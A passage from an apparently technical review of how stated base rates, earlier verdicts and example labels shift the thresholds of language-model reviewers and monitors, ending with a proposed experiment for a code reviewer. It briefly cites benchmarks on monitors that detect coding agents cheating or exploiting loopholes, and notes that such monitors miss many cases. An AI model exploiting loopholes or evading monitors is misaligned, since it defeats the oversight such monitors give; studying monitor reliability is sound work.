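None of these experiments told a code reviewer that bugs were common or rare, so predictions for code review have to rely on results from other tasks. Telling a reviewer that bugs are rare would most likely raise its threshold, leading to more misses and fewer false alarms. The size of the effect is much less certain, especially if the prompt gives no number, because "rare" could mean one item in ten or one in a thousand.

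In this example, the detector again has d′ = 2, misses and false alarms are equally harmful, and the threshold is set for a base rate of 50%. The operator then adds a sentence correctly stating that 1% of the items are faulty. The table shows the results for 10,000 items if the model makes no adjustment, half the ideal adjustment, the full ideal adjustment or twice the ideal adjustment.

| Adjustment to the stated 1% | Misses among 100 faulty items | False alarms among 9,900 correct items |
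|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1,571 |
| Half | 56 | 157 |
| Full | 90 | 5 |
| Double | 100 | 0 |

A model that overreacts as some of Laubrock's did would flag nothing. A model that makes only half of the adjustment misses fewer errors than the ideal observer, which is not necessarily a fault. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is about 1.15 instead of 2.3, so half of the adjustment is almost exactly right. The sentence about rarity contains no information about how harmful each kind of mistake is, so a model that followed it perfectly could still set the wrong threshold for the job.

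If errors become rarer and nobody updates the base rate stated in the prompt, that statement won't change the miss rate. If the operator keeps it up to date, the miss rate will probably rise as errors become rarer. People also miss more errors when errors are rarer, although they seem to respond less to a rate they are told than to one they experience.

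## Do earlier verdicts and neighbouring items change what a language model flags?

When a language model reviews many items in one conversation or one long prompt, it can pick up a base rate from how many of the earlier items were faulty, even if the prompt doesn't state one. People in search experiments likewise learn how common targets are mainly from the items they see. Many operators group items this way to avoid paying for the same instructions with every item.

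Earlier items could move a model's next verdict in either direction. Under assimilation, the verdict moves toward the earlier ones, so the model flags more after flags and less after passes. Under contrast, it moves away from them, so a doubtful function looks worse after ten good ones. As errors become rarer, more of the earlier verdicts are passes, so assimilation would make the model miss a larger share of the errors, as people do. Contrast would make it miss a smaller share but raise more false alarms.

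### How neighbouring items reach a verdict

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) distinguish two channels through which a batch can influence a verdict. The text channel is the text of the other items, and the verdict channel is the verdicts the model has already written. A model that judges 25 items in order in one prompt has read the other 24 texts and written eleven verdicts by the time it reaches the twelfth item. If the items arrive one at a time in a conversation, both channels still exist, but only earlier items can influence a verdict.

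Xie and Alanwar tested the effects of earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts separately. They stopped the model just before it wrote a particular verdict, replaced either the earlier verdicts or the neighbouring texts with those from another batch, and recorded the model's probabilities for the next verdict. Replacing the verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9–26%. Deleting a model's earlier verdicts from its context would therefore not make its judgements independent of the other items in the batch.

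How items were grouped into batches had a large effect on two of three tasks. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether comments were harmful and whether short science answers were correct, 25 at a time. When the researchers regrouped the same 2,000 items at random, 11–22% of the decisions changed, compared with 4–8% when they renamed the items or reworded the instruction. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions after regrouping. On the third task, rating reviews by stars, the five smaller models' answers usually matched the true rating, and only 3–4% of their decisions changed.

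Judging items in batches hardly reduced the models' ability to distinguish items that should be flagged from those that shouldn't. For the five smaller models on the first two tasks, the area under the ROC curve in batches was within 0.033 of its value for items judged alone. The share of items flagged changed more, and the direction differed between models. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 48% either way and Qwen3-4B went from 58% to 60%. An operator who tunes a threshold on single items can't assume that it will flag the same share in batches, or predict whether the share will rise or fall.

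We can learn little from these results about the effect of error frequency, because random batches all contain roughly the same share of harmful comments. If half of all comments are harmful, the share among 24 neighbours has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so almost no batch has a share near 1%. Xie and Alanwar also found that most of the difference between groupings came from the order of the neighbours and the item's own position. The choice of neighbours accounted for 11–22% of the difference on the model's underlying scale, and the number of faulty neighbours can explain only part of that.

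Majority voting is a poor remedy. When the researchers judged each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, 52–60% of the disagreements between groupings remained. The majority verdict across fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8–18% of cases. Judging each item in a fresh context removes the influence of both earlier verdicts and neighbouring items, and an operator can avoid much of the extra computation by letting the system reuse its processing of the instructions.

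### Histories with many faults and histories with few

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) varied how often earlier verdicts were "yes" or "no". Twelve models answered yes/no questions in three tasks: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each test item came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with accurate answers. These answers were 90% "yes" in some histories, 90% "no" in others and balanced in the rest. In the code task, "no" amounts to a flag, so a mostly "yes" history resembles a stream with few errors.

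Across 84,088 calls, Temkit reports that a history of earlier answers moves the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. The paper's introduction describes this as a pull towards the prevailing answer, which would be assimilation, with a stronger pull from "no" than from "yes", but the results for each kind of history show a different pattern. Temkit's bias score is the change in the probability of a target answer. The target is "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories but "no" after mostly-"no" and balanced ones, so a negative score after either of the latter means more "yes" answers.

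| Earlier answers | Target answer | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half and half | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

All three histories made "yes" more likely, by 8.9 points on average. The published figure of five points is smaller because it averages scores with different targets, so the last row partly cancels the other two. In code review, "yes" means the code passes, so a history generally made the models more lenient.

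Two other results in Temkit's paper support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave "yes" a probability of 13% on the code items without a history. This probability rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories, as it did for Llama 3.2 3B. In the comment task, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments on all ten attempts without a history, but accepted all five on every attempt after ten mostly-"no" turns.

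In the table, "yes" answers were also about 6 points less common after a mostly-"yes" history than after a mostly-"no" one, which suggests a contrast effect. If this held for code, a model would flag slightly more when the earlier items had mostly been clean. But the table pools three tasks, and in a separate comparison on code alone, with two small models, the size of the shift did not differ reliably between the two histories.

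A history of code verdicts made GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B far more lenient, and the share of rejections in that history made little difference. After 50 code reviews in which nine-tenths of the verdicts were "no", the models gave "no" answers about 39 percentage points less often than without a history. After 50 reviews split evenly between "yes" and "no", the drop was 30 points for one model and 45 for the other, an average of 37.5. When Temkit used 50 factual questions instead, such as the capital of France, the drop shrank to 5 and 18 points.

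A history of 50 balanced turns reduces "no" answers almost as much as one that includes five mostly-"no" turns, so the skewed turns may add nothing. This casts doubt on Temkit's conclusion that five skewed turns are enough to cause the drop wherever they appear. He put them at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread through it, and kept the other 45 turns balanced. "No" answers fell by 36–39 points each time.

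Code review was the most sensitive task, with a history changing the model's usual answer in 29% of comparisons, against 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Readiness for production is a vague standard, and five outside annotators agreed poorly on which code items were clearly good, clearly bad or borderline. Bias was also stronger on items where the model's answers had often varied without a history (average score −0.135) than on items where it had always given the same answer (−0.041). Earlier verdicts are thus less likely to make the model miss an obvious security hole than a subtle fault.

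The size of the overall effect is less certain than one might expect from the large number of calls, because Temkit excluded the roughly 7% of responses that contained no clear yes or no. Under the least favourable assumption about those responses, the standardised effect shrinks from 0.17 to 0.025.

### What a model that learned the frequency would do

An ideal observer gives a useful comparison. Suppose it starts with no idea of the base rate, treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees k faulty items among n. Its probability that the next item is faulty, before it looks at that item, is

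(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten items with one fault, the observer's estimated probability that the next item is faulty is 17%. After ten items with nine faults, it is 83%, which makes the odds of a fault 25 times as high. With 50 items, the odds after 45 faults are about 59 times the odds after 5. The observer should therefore show assimilation, flagging doubtful items much more readily after a history with many faults.

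Temkit found about the same shift after 5 turns as after 50 and argues that this does not fit gradual Bayesian learning. However, the ideal observer also makes most of its adjustment early, which weakens the argument. Its log-odds gap between the two histories grows from 3.2 after ten items to only 4.1 after fifty.

The direction of the shifts is better evidence. The leniency after a balanced history could reflect learning, since GPT-4.1 Nano rejected most code at first and may have started with a high estimate of how much code under review is bad. A history in which half the code was fine would then justify more leniency. Learning would not explain why the mostly-"no" history, in which nine-tenths of the code was bad, increased leniency at least as much.

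Llama 3.2 3B is a partial exception. As the number of earlier turns grew from 5 to 50, its probability of passing code rose by a further 13 points when those turns were mostly "yes", but by only 4 points when they were mostly "no". A model that was gradually learning that faults are rare would show this pattern. However, this is a single result from a 3-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4.1 Nano did not clearly repeat it.

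### After a model has checked and repaired something

Unlike AMEL, *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* measured false alarms and hits separately. Three open models checked step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. In one condition, the context included an earlier exchange in which the same model had checked and then repaired a different solution. In the control condition, the earlier exchange was the same length but on a task that involved no checking.

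The earlier check lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control in all 15 combinations of three models and five prompt wordings. The table compares the earlier check with an empty context for one of those wordings.

| Model | False alarms, empty context | False alarms, after a check and repair | Hits, empty context | Hits, after a check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
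| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | 15.7% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | 19.7% | 90.1% | 88.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69.1% | 62.6% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

Both rates fell, as they would if the threshold had risen. The criterion rose in all 15 combinations, reliably in 13, and d′ did not change reliably in any. But the test for d′ was only half as sensitive, so discrimination may have improved slightly. The change was useful at this threshold. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 plainly wrong, including one that flagged a calculation the model's own output described as correct.

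The study says its result contradicts AMEL because it accepts AMEL's stated direction without question. Once AMEL's scores are converted into "yes" answers, both results show that earlier judgements make later ones more lenient.

They also agree, at least for Ministral, on the effect of an earlier error. When the earlier solution contained a real error, Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by a further 4 to 6 points with all five wordings. In the ordinary exchanges, all the earlier solutions were correct, but Ministral had wrongly reported an error in 33 of 50. Its false-alarm rate was 10 points lower after those 33 and almost unchanged after the other 17. Reporting one error seems to have made Ministral less likely to report another, which is a contrast effect.

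Results from the two Qwen models do not confirm this last point. One model ended 37 of its 50 "repairs" of faulty solutions with the verdict "correct", so in most cases the last verdict in its context was not a reported error. The other showed a clear difference with only one wording. Gemma 4 31B was an exception to the general leniency. Its false-alarm rate was 1.6 points higher after a check and repair than after the control, but the researchers had excluded it because instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected it.

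Step-by-step reasoning reduced the two Qwen models' false alarms to about 6% of correct solutions. An earlier check lowered this rate by a further 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, a relative reduction similar to the one without reasoning.

### The effect of the last verdict

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, looked for such effects within long batches. Three commercial models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance.

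Some of this gap arises because each proposal appears only once in a batch, so accepting one leaves a slightly weaker set. If Gemini always gave the same verdict on the same proposal and ignored everything else, the gap would be 1/29, or 3.4 points. That is the most that the shrinking set can explain, so at least 3 points must have another cause. Li and Ding also fitted a model that separates the quality of each proposal from the effect of earlier verdicts, and found that an acceptance lowered the chance of another acceptance for all three judges. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, verdicts up to three places back also had an effect.

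This is a contrast effect, but it would be small in a stream of code changes. This estimate assumes that passing a change corresponds to accepting a proposal and that the full gap of 6.4 points applies. If the share of passes among preceding items rose from 50% to 99%, the chance of passing the next item would then fall by about 3 points. As errors became rarer, the model would miss a slightly smaller share of them and raise slightly more false alarms. The estimate is rough because a reviewer may reasonably compare proposals with one another, whereas the previous function does not change whether the next one has a bug.

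Differences between batches were larger. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, yet strictness varied between batches with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 1.08 on the log-odds scale. In a batch one standard deviation stricter than average, the odds of acceptance were lower by a factor of two to three. If an experimenter compared one batch with many errors to one with few, this variation alone could look like an effect of error frequency.

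### Labelled examples in the prompt

Operators often include a few examples with correct verdicts to show the model what they want. These examples have their own base rate of errors, and the evidence suggests that the model's verdicts shift towards it (assimilation). *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on judging whether answers to questions about videos were correct. The prompt contained four examples, and the number labelled "Yes", for a correct answer, varied from one to three while the answers under review stayed the same.

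The researchers report how many wrong answers the model accepted and how many correct ones it rejected. Two human annotators judged which answers were correct, and a language model settled their disagreements. If a wrong answer counts as a faulty item and a rejection as a flag, these counts give the hit rate, false-alarm rate, criterion and d′. The table shows these measures for 200 answers from one of the two datasets.

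| Examples labelled "Yes" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 62% | 27% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 54% | 37% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 62% | 32% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 of 4 | 24% | 6% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

When most of the examples were correct, the model missed 76% of the wrong answers, compared with 38–46% when the examples were balanced. Its criterion for flagging an answer rose by about one standard deviation, while its d′, which measures how well it separates wrong answers from correct ones, stayed within the range of the other sets. This is the pattern expected from a low-prevalence effect in a detector. On the second dataset, the model missed 71% of the wrong answers with mostly correct examples and 42–48% with the other sets.

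When most of the examples were wrong, the model did not shift as much towards rejection. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that it already leaned towards acceptance, so more "Yes" labels reinforced this tendency, while more "No" labels had to overcome it. They did not record the model's probabilities for the two answers, which would have allowed them to test this explanation.

The result depends on a single set of mostly correct examples, which also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix cannot explain so large a jump, because acceptance differed by only about 9 points between question types. That makes the mix an unlikely cause, but testing three other sets with the same share of "Yes" labels would have been more convincing. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B and may not react as sharply.

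### Do retrieved cases explain the disagreement?

Labelled examples produced assimilation, while sequences of a model's own verdicts mostly produced weak contrast. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They studied models that decide on refunds and insurance claims with the help of similar past cases, and they varied the facts and the recorded decisions of those cases separately.

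In the main experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided 65 requests under nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the games shop Steam. All were close calls, which the model had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours. Each request came with three past cases that were copies of it with a few details changed. The table shows the share of requests that the model approved. Without past cases, it approved 55%.

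| Decisions on record | Past cases with facts that support approval | Past cases with facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| All "deny" | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions in all three past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by about 42 points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Approval was 26 points lower when those cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. A request with three hours of play may look worse next to three cases with less than two. The drop was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so the model was not just using the past cases to find the right answer.

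When the recorded decisions matched the facts, approval was 44% after approvable cases and 29% after deniable ones, a net assimilation of 15 points. When the past cases were instead near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their recorded decisions from denied to approved raised approval by only 9 points. Approvable facts still lowered it by 22. If these two effects add up, as they almost exactly did for near-copies of the request being judged, an accurate history would produce a net contrast, with approval about 13 points lower after approvable cases than after deniable ones.

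Successive items in an ordinary stream, such as code changes in one project, have some things in common but seldom differ in just one detail. Recorded verdicts should therefore pull the next verdict toward them only weakly, while the facts of the earlier items should push it away. This fits the contrast that Li and Ding found, and AMEL's finding of fewer "yes" answers after mostly-"yes" histories. Yao and colleagues tested this more directly by having DeepSeek decide three clear-cut cases itself earlier in the conversation. It approved the next request 9 points less often after approvable cases than after deniable ones, but the interval ran from −27 to +5 points, so there may have been no effect.

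The explanation does not account for why the labels in Ahmad and colleagues' prompts strongly influenced the model's answers, even though the examples were about other questions. A model may follow labels more closely when the prompt presents them as examples to imitate than when they are a record of its own work, or the older model may imitate more. None of these studies compared the two arrangements with the same model and items. The opposing effects of facts and recorded decisions also do not explain why a balanced history makes models more lenient, since the effects of equal numbers of good and bad cases should roughly cancel out.

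These effects also apply mainly to close calls. When Yao and colleagues used past cases from another request, switching the recorded decisions moved approval by 11.5 points on close calls and 4 points on other requests. A detector would most likely show the effect on subtle errors and on correct items that look suspicious. If crude errors disappear as a stream improves, neighbouring items can influence the verdicts on a larger share of the remaining errors.

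### Clusters with different shares of benign traces

The *TRACE* benchmark (2026), which tests whether models can detect cheating in the traces of coding agents, comes closer to changing the base rate within a context. Its detectors read clusters of up to ten traces, of which 25%, 50% or 90% are benign. *TRACE* concludes that more benign traces help detection, which would be the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. The benign traces might show the model what ordinary work on a task looks like and so make the cheating stand out.

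But the "detection rate" behind this conclusion is macro-F1, which depends on the share of benign traces. A detector with a fixed 60% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate would have a macro-F1 of 0.68 when 25% of the traces were benign, 0.79 at 50% and 0.84 at 90%. This increase would come entirely from the make-up of the clusters. Showing that benign neighbours improve detection would require comparing hit and false-alarm rates on the same traces in clusters with different shares of cheating.

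## Which experiments can show that error frequency itself changes a detector?

To show that error frequency changes a detector, an experiment has to vary the frequency and keep everything else the same. Benchmarks for trace monitors generally don't vary it. AutoMonitor-Bench has a fixed base rate of 50%, and the monitors that Yang and colleagues tested read one response at a time. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that search agents' traces for attacks and other anomalies. In test sets with both normal and anomalous traces, between 16% and 86% were anomalous, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper's search for evaluations was not systematic, so it may have missed some.

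Researchers can calculate a detector's precision at a lower base rate without testing it there. Abbasi and colleagues did this for a simple classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 by giving faulty traces less weight. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every hit. In an earlier version, they had discarded faulty traces until these made up only 2% of the sample, which made the confidence interval about 2.5 times as wide. Weighting is therefore the better way to find the precision of a fixed detector. But it assumes that the hit and false-alarm rates are the same at every base rate, so it cannot test whether they are. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) avoids the problem with F1 by leaving that metric out, but this also addresses only how the base rate affects the calculation, not whether it changes the detector's hit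 and false-alarm rates.

### Why comparing repositories is not enough

Comparing a detector's hit rate in a repository with many bugs to its hit rate in one with few can be misleading. Medical researchers have made the equivalent comparison many times, and their results show this problem.

*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of diagnostic tests. A test's hit rate or false-alarm rate differed by up to 40 percentage points between the studies where the disease was rarest and those where it was most common. The difference was statistically reliable in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses. False alarms tended to be more frequent where the disease was more common, but the hit rate showed no consistent trend.

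Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies and found that hit rates and false-alarm rates both tended to be higher where the disease was more common. By their estimates, a test with 80% hits and 10% false alarms in the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence would have about 85% hits and 19% false alarms in the quarter with the highest. The calculated criterion is therefore about 0.3 higher where the disease is rare, as if the test had become stricter. Some of these tests depend on a person reading a scan or a slide, so the human low-prevalence effect could contribute, but the trend was similar across types of test, including blood tests.

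A likely cause is the spectrum effect, since specialist clinics see more cases of a disease than family doctors do, and more severe ones. Murad and colleagues also mention imperfect reference labels and differing cut-offs. They could not separate these causes, partly because only 7 of the 92 systematic reviews they used had compared subgroups by prevalence.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 3%. The second tests the general population and finds a hit rate of 72% and a false alarm rate of 8%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's rates and a 50% chance by the second's.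 A benchmark that combines confirmed vulnerabilities with unsuspicious functions resembles the hospital study.

Detectors' results depend at least as strongly on the kinds of errors being checked as on how often errors occur. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to spot insecure code and similar violations. The detector missed none of these violations in coding tasks but missed 86% of the cases where a model had exploited a loophole in a coding task. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), language models distinguished faulty from correct records much better when the fault was a wrong dose or patient identifier than when it was a missing step.

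A detector's precision also depends on how hard the correct items are to tell from errors. The classifier that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless traces but 39% of harmless traces that were meant to be hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of traces were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless traces and 3.9% with only hard ones.

A lower hit rate in a cleaner repository is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to frequency. Comparing common and rare kinds of error has a similar weakness. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), language models were much worse at diagnosing very rare diseases, but those diseases also appear less often in the text that models learn from. The study does not claim to separate the effect of rarity itself from the effect of having less training text.

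### Removing the other explanations

To keep a changing mix of items from distorting the comparison, researchers can have the detector judge the same target functions at every base rate. They set the base rate with the other functions around the targets and compare only the verdicts on the targets. If the detector flags the same function less often when errors around it are rarer, the function cannot have become harder.

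Each target needs a faulty version and a correct one that differ only in a planted error. With faulty versions alone, the researcher could not tell a higher threshold from poorer discrimination. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models already caught nearly every fault, so a test without correct recommendations would not have shown the 21-point rise in false alarms. Among the monitors that Yang and colleagues tested, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54), so a ranking by miss rate is partly a ranking of thresholds. If the detector gives scores, the researcher should compare whole ROC curves, because a change in threshold only moves the detector along its curve, while a change in discrimination changes the curve itself.

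The researcher should also record the reason for each flag, because a detector could flag a faulty function for a harmless variable name and still score a hit. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores findings by the reason given, because its task is to judge whether documents are up to date, and it is easy to flag a document for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues also checked reasons and found that 98% of hits named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. Reasons can also help explain misses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* suggests that some models identify an error but do not treat it as grounds for a flag, which points to their threshold for flagging as the cause of the miss.

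An experiment must include some targets that are hard enough for the detector's verdict to change. Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek's decisions had varied, but such requests have to be chosen separately for each model. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same decision twice on 32 of 34 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on a different set of 32 of them. An experiment should also include obvious errors, because results for close calls alone would overstate the effect on a whole stream.

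Any earlier text might change a verdict, whatever error rate it conveys, so the experiment needs one condition with a fresh context and one with filler (text of the same length with nothing to review). *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the models whose verdicts changed most with relevant context also tended to change most with irrelevant context. Temkit tried filler with only two of his twelve models and one of his three tasks, so the cause of the shifts in the other models and tasks remains unclear. Yao and colleagues used a lookup that returned no past cases as a control, which let them measure the effect of each kind of case rather than only the difference between them. Compared with the control, past cases that deserved approval lowered approval by 22 points, while cases that deserved denial had no reliable effect.

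An experiment then has to vary three rates separately: the rate stated in the prompt, the share of earlier functions that are faulty, and the share that the recorded verdicts flag. In an ordinary stream, the last two fall together as errors become rarer. If they push the next verdict in opposite directions, as facts and recorded decisions did in the study by Yao and colleagues, two large effects could nearly cancel out.

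The stated error rate is the easiest to vary. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) varied it for AI code reviewers, using 360 issues from software projects, each with one patch (a proposed fix) that passed the tests and one that failed. Four models judged the same patches in separate calls, with a prompt that gave the failure rate as either 50% or 10%. Stating the lower rate reduced the models' estimates of the chance of failure by 9 to 24 percentage points on average, which is direct evidence that the stated rate changes how AI reviewers judge the same code.

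It is less clear whether the models reacted by the right amount. An ideal observer would divide the odds of failure by nine, which lowers a 50% chance to 10% but a 99% chance only to 92%. The right average change therefore depends on how certain the models were about each patch. An average across passing and failing patches also can't show whether the models got better or worse at telling the two apart.

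Kudum and colleagues also repeated some calls with an unchanged prompt. When they changed the stated costs of mistakes in a separate comparison, the models' estimates moved by 14 to 17 points on average, only 2 to 7 points more than between two calls with the same prompt. Without the repeated calls, random variation would have looked like a large effect of the stated costs.

The researcher should also use several wordings of the prompt. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models that check citations, a single change in wording moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points. For GPT-5.1, shorter instructions cut the rate from 58% to 21%. Laubrock found that simply including a base-rate sentence shifted the criterion by 0.42 on average. The researcher should therefore compare a prompt that states a rate of 1% with the same prompt stating 50%, not with one that omits the sentence.

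### A complete experiment for a code reviewer

Suppose a company wants to know whether its language-model reviewer misses a larger share of bugs when bugs become rarer. It takes 300 correct functions from its repositories and plants a bug in a copy of each, making 300 pairs of target functions. It uses a separate pool of functions, also in correct and faulty versions, to build a history of 100 earlier reviews for each pair. The bugs range from obvious to subtle.

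When errors are common, 50 of the 100 functions in the history contain a bug. When errors are rare, the same functions appear in the same order, but 49 of those 50 are replaced with their correct versions. The company itself writes the verdicts in the history, which flag either 50 functions or one. The prompt states that either 50% or 1% of functions contain a bug. Combining the two levels of these three rates gives eight conditions. Four more conditions have no earlier reviews and present the target either alone or after filler, with each stated rate.

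Each target comes last in a separate call. The model never sees the other targets, so their planted errors do not make errors more common in its context. People cannot be tested this way because they remember the planted errors they have seen.

The company prepares four versions of the prompt by combining two wordings with two orders of the answer options. It assigns one version to each pair of targets and uses that version in all twelve conditions. The twelve conditions take 7,200 verdicts, and repeating one of them unchanged takes another 600. The table lists the comparisons.

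| Question | Comparison | Kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does earlier text matter at all? | Filler or no earlier text | Target, stated rate |
| Do earlier reviews matter, whatever their error rate? | History or filler | Target, stated rate |
| Does the stated rate matter? | Prompt states 1% or 50% | Target, earlier functions and verdicts |
| Do errors in earlier functions matter? | 1 or 50 faulty functions | Target, stated rate, earlier verdicts |
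| Do earlier verdicts matter? | 1 or 50 flags | Target, stated rate, earlier functions |
| What happens in an ordinary stream? | 1 faulty function and 1 flag, or 50 of each | Target, stated rate |

The last comparison answers the company's question, and the others help to explain the result. Suppose the reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 12% when errors are common, which gives a d′ of about 2. The next table shows what each hypothesis predicts when errors are rare. The size of the change is an example, chosen to match a drop in the hit rate from 80% to 70%.

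| Hypothesis | Hits | False alarms | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency has no effect | 80% | 12% | 0.92 |
| The threshold rises (assimilation) | 70% | 7% | 0.92 |
| The threshold falls (contrast) | 88% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Discrimination gets worse, with the same criterion | 70% | 20% | 0.83 |

A higher threshold and poorer discrimination both reduce hits to 70%, but false alarms fall with a higher threshold and rise with poorer discrimination. If earlier reviews simply make the model more lenient, as several context studies suggest, hits and false alarms will both be lower after a history of reviews than after filler text, and equally low whether errors in that history were rare or common.

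The experiment could detect a weak response to error frequency. An ideal observer with no prior information about the base rate would estimate it at about 2% after seeing one fault in 100 functions, and at 50% after seeing 50. If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, its criterion would be about 2 standard deviations higher at the lower rate, and its hit rate would fall below 20%. A drop in hit rate from 80% to 70% requires a rise of only 0.32, about a sixth as much.

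A history with 50 bugs gives the model 50 examples of what bugs look like, which could help it tell faulty functions from correct ones. The company can test this by leaving the target's own kind of bug out of half of the histories. In half of the eight history conditions, most of the verdicts on faulty functions are wrong. Temkit warns that wrong verdicts in a history might affect the model differently from correct ones, so the company should also run some histories without any verdicts.

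### How many functions it needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the hit rates in two conditions with different targets, and p̄ their average. The number of faulty functions needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For hit rates of 80% and 70%, n is about 293. If the company planted no errors and the base rate was 1%, it would need about 29,300 functions to get 293 faulty ones, and someone would have to identify which were faulty.

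Judging the same targets after both histories saves most of this effort, because differences in difficulty between targets no longer matter. What counts is the share of targets whose verdict changes between the histories, D:

n = [1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 10% of verdicts change, all from hit to miss, the company needs only 77 faulty targets. If 15% change from hit to miss and 5% from miss to hit, it needs 155. If the verdicts were so erratic that the results in the two conditions were unrelated, 38% would change and the company would again need 296, even though both conditions would still use the same functions. The experiment above uses 300 pairs because the false-alarm rate changes less than the hit rate, and detecting a fall in false alarms from 12% to 7% takes roughly 300 correct targets if one verdict in ten changes.

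This design reduces the amount of labelled code needed but doesn't reduce computation. The eight history conditions require 4,800 verdicts, each given after 100 other functions, so the model has to process 480,000 preceding functions. It can process each history once and reuse it for both the faulty and correct versions of a target, which halves this work.

Using one history for many targets would take even less work, but it is risky. Li and Ding found that strictness varied widely between batches of the same proposals. At a hit rate of 75%, a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, within the range they reported, amounts to about 15 percentage points. Hit rates after one rare-error history and one common-error history could therefore easily differ by more than 10 points by chance. Functions from the same repository also resemble each other, so the company should calculate confidence intervals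 by resampling whole repositories, as Kudum and colleagues did.

No known study uses this whole design, though one may exist. Yao and colleagues come closest, but they studied approvals instead of error detection, used only three past cases at a time, and did not state a base rate in their prompts. Kudum and colleagues gave their code reviewers no history.

### Estimating misses in a real stream

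An experiment with planted errors can show whether error frequency changes a detector, but not how many real errors the detector misses in everyday use. Developers usually check only the items it flags. To estimate its hit rate, the share of real errors it catches, someone also has to check items it passed.

A simple random sample of the unflagged items gives a very uncertain estimate of the hit rate. Suppose the reviewer flags 200 of 10,000 functions, and 100 of the flags are right. The company then checks 500 of the 9,800 unflagged functions and finds two bugs. This suggests about 39 missed bugs and a hit rate of 72%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 142 missed bugs, so the hit rate could be from 41% to 90%.

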